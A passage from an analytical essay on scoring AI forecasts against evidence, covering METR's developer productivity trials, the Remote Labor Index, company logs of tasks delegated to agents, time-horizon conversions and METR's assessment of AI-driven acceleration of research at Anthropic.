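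*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI agents on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The agent has to gather context and use tools, as an employee would, and Epoch AI marks the result by the standards it expects of people. In an earlier attempt, the researcher Anson Ho found that AI failed every task he took from his own job. By October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the marking scheme.

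That doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs. A report can meet two thirds of the requirements and still be unpublishable. Partial marks are good for tracking progress because they rise before any whole job succeeds, but a forecast that agents will do a piece of work should be scored by the number of whole jobs that someone would accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Epoch AI is a single research organisation with exacting readers, so its standard is probably higher than many offices would set.

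*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) evaluates agents from a customer's point of view. It gave them freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measured how often judges found the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

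This is the best evidence that agents can improve as quickly at work judged by people as at work judged by tests. The odds of success rose about 27-fold in 13 months. On GPT-5's curve for METR's software tasks, a rise that large corresponds to about six doublings of the time horizon, or roughly one every two months, which is faster than any of METR's own doubling times. The curve's slope comes from a different kind of work, and a steeper slope would mean fewer doublings, but it would have to be much steeper for progress on the index to look slow. The rise may be so fast partly because a project succeeds only when everything in it is good enough, so the score jumps once agents have mastered most of the parts.

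Forecasts that sound alike can differ in accuracy when checked against the index. A forecast that agents would match professionals on some freelance projects by the end of 2025 was barely right, because agents did so on one project in forty. A forecast of "most projects" by then was at least ten months too early, because the best published score in November 2026 was still below half.

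## Using randomized trials of developers

METR's 2025 trial timed experienced developers on their own work, with and without AI, to measure whether they get more done when they can use it. A maintainer's verdict on an agent's code doesn't show this.

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the projects were about ten years old and had more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years. Becker says the projects included the Haskell compiler and the machine learning library scikit-learn, and the participants ranked about third, on average, among their projects' contributors. They knew the code far better than the contractors whose times set METR's human baselines.

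METR paid the developers $150 an hour to do work they already wanted to do. They split any issue that looked likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When they could, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Otherwise they could not use any generative AI, including AI code completion.

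The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and each issue took two hours on average. The hours they reported include time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. The trial is close to acceptance grading because the reported time covers all work until it meets the project's standards.

### From reported hours to a percentage

Becker and colleagues wanted to know the percentage change in completion time:

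S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A positive S means that the work took longer with AI. Dividing the raw averages gives 34%, but that is too high. By chance, the coin flips had put slightly longer issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time an issue took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms don't explain. Including F lets the regression compare issues of similar expected length. The developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so the flip could not influence them. β is the remaining difference in log time between the two groups, and S = exp(β) − 1. The estimate of β was about 0.17, which gives an S of 19% (95%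 interval 2% to 39%).

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a trivial slowdown to a severe one, but not with the speedup that almost everyone expected. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%. Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and on average they forecast cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

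### Why the work took longer

The slowdown is odd because developers who find AI slow can stop using it. Becker and colleagues think the developers kept using it because they didn't notice the slowdown. The researchers examined 21 possible explanations and found supporting evidence for five, including this one.

Three of the others concern the developers' knowledge and the size of their projects. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of task developers knew best. By contrast, one developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically when someone saves a change, thought AI had saved three hours. Developers also said AI did worse in large, complicated codebases. AI also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older software relied on it.

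The fifth explanation is low reliability. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three quarters of the developers read every line of AI-written code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to it. On issues where AI was allowed, they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.

Becker and colleagues also looked for faults in the trial that could have produced the result:

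| Possible fault | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developers misreported their hours | Use the length of the screen recordings instead | 25% slowdown, against 24% from reported hours on the same issues |
| Cursor was an unfamiliar editor | Keep only developers who used similar editors with and without AI | 24% slowdown |
| Developers dropped awkward issues | Keep only developers who finished every issue | 21% slowdown |
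| Changes that nobody had reviewed yet needed more work | Add an hour of later work to those in one group and none to those in the other | 14% or 23% slowdown, depending on the group |
| Developers ignored the rules | Watch the recordings | AI used on 3 of 54 issues that forbade it, and unused on about 16% of those that allowed it |

None of these faults explains the slowdown, but it is harder to tell whether the developers lacked skill with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed down about as much as the rest. One developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience appeared to be about 25% faster with AI. A second developer then reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, and adding that person's issues brought the estimate for developers with more than 50 hours to roughly zero. Comparisons like these rest on a few dozen issues each,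 and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one of them.

Domenic Denicola, who maintains jsdom, a JavaScript version of much of a web browser, has described taking part in the trial. He did 19 tasks over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI. With AI, a performance problem he expected to take half an hour and a batch of tests he expected to take one hour each took more than four hours. He doesn't treat these two cases as proof that AI slowed him down, since he overestimated some tasks and underestimated others both with and without AI.

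Denicola's main complaint was that the agent didn't follow the style of the surrounding code, despite plenty of examples in neighbouring folders. After he refined his instructions, it would write three or four good tests in a row and then go wrong in some bizarre way, and he had to restart it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numeric constant that isn't in the web standard, apparently because older parts of the standard have similar ones. Denicola had little experience with coding agents but doubts this mattered much, because he found them easy to learn.

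### Felt speed and measured speed

The developers' impression of how AI affected their speed was wrong by 39 percentage points, but they could tell longer issues from shorter ones. Their forecasts of how long issues would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI.

Denicola's account suggests a reason. He found getting the agent to do everything game-like and more engaging than writing repetitive code, but he doubts it was faster. Without AI, he just sat down and coded. Some other developers also found work less effortful with AI, and 69% of participants kept using Cursor after the trial. Perhaps they accepted slower work because it was easier, but that would not explain why they thought they had been faster.

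This matters for scoring because surveys are much cheaper than trials. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When asked how much AI changed the value of their work, respondents gave median answers between 1.4 and 2 times.

Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. In a hypothetical example, a researcher spends eight hours a day fixing bugs, which AI does not speed up. But AI can build a dashboard in one hour that would take eight by hand, so the researcher now spends seven hours on bugs and one on a dashboard. Without AI, that day's output would have taken 15 hours, which makes the researcher almost twice as fast. If the dashboard is worth only as much as an hour and a half of bug fixing, the day's work is worth about 6% more than a day spent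 only on bugs.

The survey respondents also estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Most of the trial's issues date from February and March of that year, and developers in the trial worked at about 0.84 times their usual speed with AI. The survey and the trial covered different groups and used different measures, so both figures could be right, but METR is sceptical of the survey estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR also examined seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more. It could see the results of two people's work, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

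Subtracting 39 points from every survey answer would not solve the problem. METR knows of only one study, its own trial, that compared developers' estimates with measurements for the same people and the same quantity. That trial covered 16 people in early 2025, which is not enough to correct the answers of everyone surveyed since. METR (2026) made a similar criticism of an in-house survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report.

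### The follow-up that developers wouldn't finish

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The new developers worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones. Together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR published its raw estimates in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
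|---|---|---|
| Original 16, February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the 16, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

People on social media soon reported the middle row as an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026) corrected this in *METR's developer productivity research*. The figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes a slowdown.

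Selection effects also distort both new estimates. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience of the study.

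Most of these problems make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would halve the time for 30 of them and save 5% on the other 70. If the developer submits only the 70 hours, the measured saving is 5%, but the saving across all 100 hours is 18.5%.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Many developers now run several agents at once, or do other work while an agent runs, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some said the quality or documentation of the finished work depended on whether they had used AI, so the two groups of tasks were no longer quite the same.

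METR thinks the developers in its trial were probably faster with AI by early 2026 but regards the trial as very weak evidence of how much faster. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) makes a stronger claim, describing the acceleration from recent models as material. An outside analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimates an overall time saving of 6%, with savings of 5% to 25% in different contexts. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises the overall figure to about 20%, but the analyst deliberately chose inputs that favour a large speedup and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

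These results are enough to score a modest forecast. Suppose someone predicted in 2022 that AI would make experienced developers faster on their own projects by the end of 2025. That wasn't true in the spring of 2025, and METR thought it probably was by early 2026, so the forecast was about right. If the forecast had specified that AI would cut developers' time by a quarter, a scorer could not use the second trial to settle it, because developers held back the tasks most likely to show savings that large.

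METR is considering several other designs, including paying more for short, intensive experiments, giving everyone the same fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but METR expects it to make recruitment even harder. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers the company's research progress and isn't a trial. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

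### Trials that found gains

Earlier trials of coding assistants mostly found that they helped, sometimes a great deal. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, asked programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as they could. Some had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, and they were 56% faster. Becker and colleagues compare this with four other trials, by teams led by Paradis, Weber, Cui and Gambacorta:

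| Trial | Task | Experienced developers who knew the code well | Outcome | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | set by the researchers | no | time | 56% faster |
| Paradis and colleagues | set by the researchers | no | time | 21% faster |
| Weber and colleagues | set by the researchers | no | task requirements met | 65% more |
| Cui and colleagues | normal work | yes | changes submitted | 26% more |
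| Gambacorta and colleagues | normal work | yes | lines of code | 55% more |
| Becker and colleagues | normal work | yes | time on issues defined in advance | 19% slower |

Differences between the AI models can't explain why METR's result is so much worse, because the earlier trials used weaker models, as far as anyone has reported, and still found gains. The trials with set tasks gave people small, new projects, so they didn't have to fit their work into old code, and nobody had the advantage over the AI of knowing the code for five years. A simple web server is also the kind of program that probably appears many times in a model's training data. Other studies have tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers most, which is further evidence that experience matters here.

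The two trials of normal work are a closer match, but they counted output, and AI can increase output without getting more done. It can write longer code for the same job, or people can split one change into several. In METR's data, developers using AI wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the issue to take without it. Those issues took 19% longer with AI, so developers wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked. The 47% figure is not statistically significant, but if it is about right, a trial that counted lines would have reported a sizable gain from the same work.

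This doesn't prove that the output gains in the other two trials were illusory, since some of the extra changes and lines of code were probably useful. A scorer should still prefer a trial that defines the task before deciding who gets AI, and should check that the trial's workers resemble those in the forecast. A forecast about new programmers starting small projects can be right even if the slowdown METR found is real.

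### What a trial says about agents working alone

A trial of developers can't reliably score a forecast about what agents can do alone, because a tool's usefulness to developers can differ from its ability to work without them. Copilot in 2023 completed lines and functions and couldn't carry out a long task by itself, but it made programmers much faster on a short task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone, wrote code that passed the tests on 38% of 18 issues from METR's trial, yet developers who mostly used it or its predecessor were slower.

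A little algebra shows what is missing. If explaining and checking take c minutes, and the developer redoes failed jobs by hand, a job of T minutes takes an expected c + (1 − p)T with an agent that succeeds with probability p. The change in time, as a share of T, is then

S = c/T − p

A trial measures S but not c or p. A 19% slowdown could mean that the agent always fails and that explaining the job and checking the result take 19% of the time the job would have taken without the agent. It could equally mean that the agent succeeds on 38% of jobs but that explaining and checking take 57% of that time. On a 78-minute job, the average for those 18 issues, explaining and checking would take 15 minutes in the first case and 44 in the second.

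The screen recordings suggest that the time overhead of using AI was low. On issues that allowed AI, developers spent about 13% of their time checking and cleaning up its output and waiting for it, or about 15% of the time those issues would have taken by hand. Writing instructions took more time, but is unlikely to bring the total to 57%. A low overhead is consistent with METR's reviewers finding none of the agent's attempts fit to adopt without changes, which would put p close to zero. It could also mean that developers rarely handed over a whole job and used AI for pieces of it, in which case p in the formula doesn't describe what they did.

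The trial also measured only one way of working. Denicola thinks the best hope for large gains is to write detailed descriptions of many issues, run an agent on each at the same time and review the results as they come in. An agent that takes half an hour to find a file would then barely delay the developer, who is busy with something else. Working this way could turn a slowdown into a speedup with the same agent. A gain between two trials is therefore weak evidence that agents have become better at working alone, since people may have learned to use them differently.

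### How the slowdown fits with rising horizons

The slowdown seems hard to reconcile with METR's time horizons because both date from the same few months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was about an hour, and many of the trial's issues were about that long. METR thinks automatic grading explains part of the gap. METR (2026) adds that models can be trained on any task a program can grade, so such benchmarks tend to overstate real-world performance unless they are more realistic than the labs' training tasks.

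Becker gives further explanations in his talk. METR puts a lot of effort and computing into getting the best out of a model, while Cursor at the time may not have done so. He also points to the difference between how long tasks take newcomers and maintainers, to messier tasks, and to the high reliability developers need before they can stop checking the AI's work.

On the 18 issues from the trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about as often as its time horizon predicts, even with METR's basic setup. This suggests that the trial's issues were not too hard for the model and that Cursor's weaker setup was not the main cause, though Cursor may still have got less out of the model. The stronger explanations are that passing the tests left much of the job undone and that the developers were quick at doing the job themselves.

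Timing also explains some of the puzzle. By the formula above, AI saves time only when p exceeds c/T, so a tool can improve for years while still slowing people down. If explaining and checking take 40% of the time a job takes by hand, a success rate of 20% makes the work 20% slower and a success rate of 60% makes it 20% faster. Those changes are close to METR's first estimate and its later one for the ten returning developers. On GPT-5's curve, going from 20% to 60% takes a little over three doublings of the time horizon, or nine to 14 months at METR's recent growth rates. Most of the first trial's issues date from February and March 2025, and the second trial began that August, so the change came a little faster than those rates imply. Faster checking or using several agents at once could explain the difference, and so could chance, because the later group had only ten developers.

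## Using company records of work handed to agents

Trials like METR's have become hard to run because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Companies that build agents can also use logs of the real work their staff hand to agents every day. These logs record what people asked for and often how it turned out. To get a success rate from them, a company has to decide which tasks to count, how much help to allow and who judges the result, and estimate how long each task would have taken a person.

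### From a log to a success rate

The logs contain only work that someone chose to give an agent. In its September report, OpenAI counted only the tasks whose outcomes it could determine. The tasks came from everyone in its research organisation, including some people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can change the measured success rate a lot. In a hypothetical example, staff hand over 100 tasks, 30 have unclear outcomes, and agents succeed on 46% of the other 70. With 32 known successes, the true rate across all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Unclear outcomes are probably most common in open-ended work, where agents tend to do worse, so the published rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

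OpenAI estimated how long each task would take a human, without timing anyone, and sorted the tasks into bands such as two to four hours. If these estimates are as rough as METR's for its benchmark tasks, that band could easily include some tasks that take half an hour and some that take all day.

An AI classifier, rather than a prewritten test or the person who requested the work, judged whether the agent succeeded. If the classifier mislabeled 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent that truly succeeded on 40% of tasks would score 42%, but one that succeeded on 95% would score only 86%. Such errors make highly reliable agents look less reliable, which is a reason to be careful with any 80% horizon estimated from logs.

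In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. Counting only unassisted successes would therefore cut the success rate for tasks of that length by more than half.

OpenAI says in that report that it met its autumn 2025 target of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows people to intervene, so a scorer who required unassisted work would probably count the target as missed. Even in October, agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone.

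### OpenAI's figures for October 2026

OpenAI published its newer figures on 18 November. They cover tasks that agents finished without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so a scorer shouldn't join these figures to the September ones.

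Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. If one in ten of all tasks moved from serving code to monitoring, the overall success rate would rise by more than five points without any improvement in the agents.

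A shift between these two kinds of work probably doesn't explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, since more than 40% of all the tasks in the band would have had to move from one kind to the other. But researchers may also have learned to pick easier tasks of the same kind, and the breakdown can't rule that out.

Agents that fail more than half the time can still be valuable to people who run several at once. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. In interviews, though, staff criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop".

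### Harder work for better agents

People tend to hand over harder work as agents improve, so a success rate can stand still while ability grows. In an invented example, a company's two-hour tasks are either tidy or messy:

| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tidy tasks | 50% | 70% |
| Success on messy tasks | 10% | 30% |
| Share of delegated tasks that are tidy | 90% | 40% |
| Overall success rate | 46% | 46% |

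The agents improved by 20 points on both kinds of task, but the overall rate did not change because staff had started to trust them with messy work. The developers who held back tasks from METR's follow-up trial caused a similar distortion.

There is good evidence that requests are getting harder. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues estimated how long each request to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would take an experienced person. Among people with individual accounts, the share who had submitted at least one task estimated at more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

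Grouping tasks by how long they take a human removes part of this effect, because longer tasks go into a different group. It doesn't help when staff hand over harder tasks of the same length. A company could remove more of the effect by estimating what October's success rate would have been with March's mix of work. It would be better still to give agents a random sample of its staff's tasks, including those nobody would have delegated.

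Staff may also have learned which tasks not to give the agents, so OpenAI's success rates could understate or overstate how much its agents improved between March and October.

### From success rates to a twelve-minute horizon

Naam converts the companies' figures into 80% horizons and compares them with horizons estimated from benchmarks, which are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, whose 80% horizon he puts at 26.7 hours, he gives ratios of 133 and 177. Dividing 26.7 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

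Twelve minutes seems very short for agents that complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks. But a rough calculation from OpenAI's two bands comes out close to it. The middles of the bands, on a logarithmic scale, are about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. With success rates of 46% and 35%, the formula for METR's curve gives:

slope: b = (logit 0.46 − logit 0.35) / ln 2 ≈ 0.66

50% horizon: 2.8 hours × exp(−0.16/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

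80% horizon: 2.2 hours × exp(−1.39/0.66) ≈ 16 minutes

The 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the success rates because it lies far below both bands. If the success rate in the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be less than 10 minutes.

The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew more than two and a half times in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Similarly, Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasters had projected. This slow growth could mean that agents aren't becoming more dependable on short jobs, or it could result from classifier errors or impossible requests.

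Google published less about its internal use. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research from end to end, and that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. These conclusions are consistent with Naam's estimate of a 9-minute horizon.

### From an index score to hours

The benchmark half of Naam's ratio starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Converting ECI points to hours requires comparing models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon, estimating how many points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, and applying that rate to newer models.

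Published figures are enough for a rough version of the calculation:

1. Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, gives its recent trend as 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which was therefore about 15 points a year.
2. METR's time horizon doubled every 89 days in roughly the earlier period, or about four times a year. One doubling then corresponds to 3.7 points.
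3. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with an 80% horizon of 1 hour 10 minutes. At 29 points a year, the index rose by about 17 points by September, which is worth 4.6 doublings.
4. Doubling 1 hour 10 minutes 4.6 times gives about 28 hours, close to Naam's 26.7.
5. Dividing 26.7 hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives the ratio of 133.

The result depends on the second step. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, METR's figure for models since 2023, one doubling would correspond to 5.5 points, the September horizon would be about 10 hours, and the ratio would be about 50.

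Naam's smaller ratios are a fairer test of the benchmarks because they match the models behind the benchmark and internal horizons. A ratio of 33 and an internal horizon of 12 minutes imply a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which at METR's recent growth rates is a delay of 15 to 22 months. The delay is longer if internal horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons.

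### Objections to the comparison

Critics have objected that the ECI is a poor basis for estimating a time horizon, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks people delegate are impossible. Naam addresses all three objections in an addendum to his essay.

The conversion is weak. If the 50% horizon is about five times the 80% horizon, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of 33 hours, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The benchmark horizons are therefore extrapolations beyond what anyone has measured well. However, Naam also compares the companies with the original *AI 2027* scenario, which projected its own time horizons, and gets ratios of 111 and 114. Those ratios are a reason to think the scenario's dates were too early for this kind of work, but they don't show that METR measured its tasks wrongly.

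It is hard to check whether Anthropic is ahead. Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because, he says, the company hasn't released figures as detailed or as good as OpenAI's. Anthropic publishes a different measure, the share of its research and development work that Claude "led", meaning Claude completed most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An Anthropic lead would have to be very large to close the gap, since a ratio of 33 would fall only to about 8 even if Anthropic's internal horizon were four times OpenAI's.

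Impossible tasks could explain more. Nobody could complete some real requests, because the data doesn't exist or the idea was never going to work. If 15% of delegated tasks were like that, agents would have to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, the 94% horizon is less than a fifth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks alone would make the measured 80% horizon more than five times too short. If the share were 20%, the measured 80% horizon would be zero. Including impossible requests makes the figure a poor measure of the agent's ability, though a defender of Naam's comparison could fairly reply that they are part of real work and affect how much people can delegate.

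The gap may be due just as much to how well the worker knows the project. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same issues. If OpenAI's estimates describe a researcher who already knows the project, a 12-minute task in its records could take a METR contractor one to three and a half hours. The ratio of 33 would then shrink to between 2 and 7.

Nobody has measured the size of any of these corrections inside OpenAI or Google, and together they could remove most of the gap. Naam has a stronger case that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, and that a horizon extrapolated from them is a bad guide to how much work a company can hand over to agents today.

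### How fast the companies are improving

In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR examined how fast the company's models are getting better. The pace of progress is a different kind of evidence because it depends on much more than what agents can do alone. Agents could speed up a company's research by finishing thousands of ten-minute jobs, even if they never complete a day-long task. If the company is short of computing power for its experiments, even agents that complete day-long tasks might barely change the pace.

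METR concluded that the capabilities of Anthropic's models on well-specified tasks were probably improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

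The main public evidence is the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

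The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's estimate was about 1.7 times before it included recent internal models. He adds that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models and no change in the rate otherwise. dprkay redrew the chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits the data quite well. On that reading, part of the measured acceleration was a one-time jump.

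METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it had no controlled experiment to separate AI's effect from that of other factors.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text, and METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. A scorer can use the index figures as evidence, but has to rely largely on METR's judgment for the overall factor of two. METR took no payment from Anthropic. It disclosed that one team member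 had received and declined a job offer from the company during the wider discussions, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's November figures should count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so agents should be speeding up research at both companies by similar amounts. OpenAI researchers' use of agents has grown roughly tenfold since July, yet the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is a reasonable worry, but OpenAI had already said in September that computing power limits its progress, and a shortage could hold down the number of experiments even if agents were preparing them much faster and better.

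Raw output is a poor guide to pace for the same reason. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That is far less than eightfold, and a company's progress can lag behind its researchers' productivity if other things hold it back.

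The pace of progress is good evidence for a forecast that AI will speed up AI research by some factor, provided that the forecast names a baseline period and a measure, but it is weak evidence for a forecast about task length. The AECI consists of benchmarks, so it is biased towards checkable work, as time horizons are. Epoch AI has its own evidence of acceleration, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to verify. METR also says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

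Even people with access to the private data can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

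## Scoring the same forecasts on every yardstick

Benchmarks, human reviews, trials and company logs now cover 2024 to late 2026, though unevenly. That is enough to score Ngo's forecast about ten-minute tasks, the expert survey's about a payment website and Kokotajlo's about AI assistants on each kind of evidence, and to see how much the results differ. A forecast counts as on time here if its date falls within the range of possible crossing dates. Kokotajlo named only a year, so any crossing in 2026 counts as on time for his forecast.

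### Crossing dates from METR's data

The dates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and from models that METR has measured since.

| Task length | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | about August 2024 (May 2024 to February 2025) | February 2025 (to April 2025) |
| 1 hour | February 2025 (to April 2025) | February 2026 (from November 2025) |
| 8 hours | February 2026 (November 2025 to November 2026) | about December 2026 (October 2026 to February 2027), extrapolated |

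GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, had a 50% horizon of five or six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. At a steady growth rate between the two, the horizon would have passed ten minutes in August 2024.

The eight-hour dates are the weakest. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model with a central estimate above eight hours, but its interval starts at 5.3 hours. By November 2026 there was little doubt that a model had passed eight hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on The Information's account of METR's update, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, but gives no success rate. If the figure is a 50% horizon, dividing it by the usual ratio of five gives an 80% horizon of about eight hours. Extrapolating from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon gives about the same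 date for reaching that level.

### Ngo's claim, phrase by phrase

Ngo gave more than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would "beat any human on any computer task" that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. A forecast that something will happen by a given date isn't wrong if it happens earlier, so calling it "too late" means only that someone who knew what was coming would have named an earlier date.

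The ten-minute threshold in Ngo's forecast may be harder to meet than METR's horizons suggest. The 50% horizon on METR's tasks passed ten minutes about 16 months before the deadline, but METR measures tasks by how long they take a newcomer, and Ngo's office worker presumably knows the job. In one project, METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If offices are similar, a task that takes the worker ten minutes is 50 minutes to three hours long on METR's scale. The 50% horizon then reaches that length between February and August 2025, and the 80% horizon between November 2025 and August 2026, a range that includes the deadline.

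"Computer task" covers much more than software work, which agents learned early. In March 2025, when the best agents had a 50% horizon of about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) described them as unable to reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance. OSWorld, the test of simple computer use in the AI Digest survey, is closer to what Ngo was talking about. If the log-odds of success on it rose steadily during 2025, agents passed 50% around July 2025 and would have passed 80% around March 2026. OSWorld doesn't sort its tasks by length, so it is only a rough stand-in for ten-minute office work.

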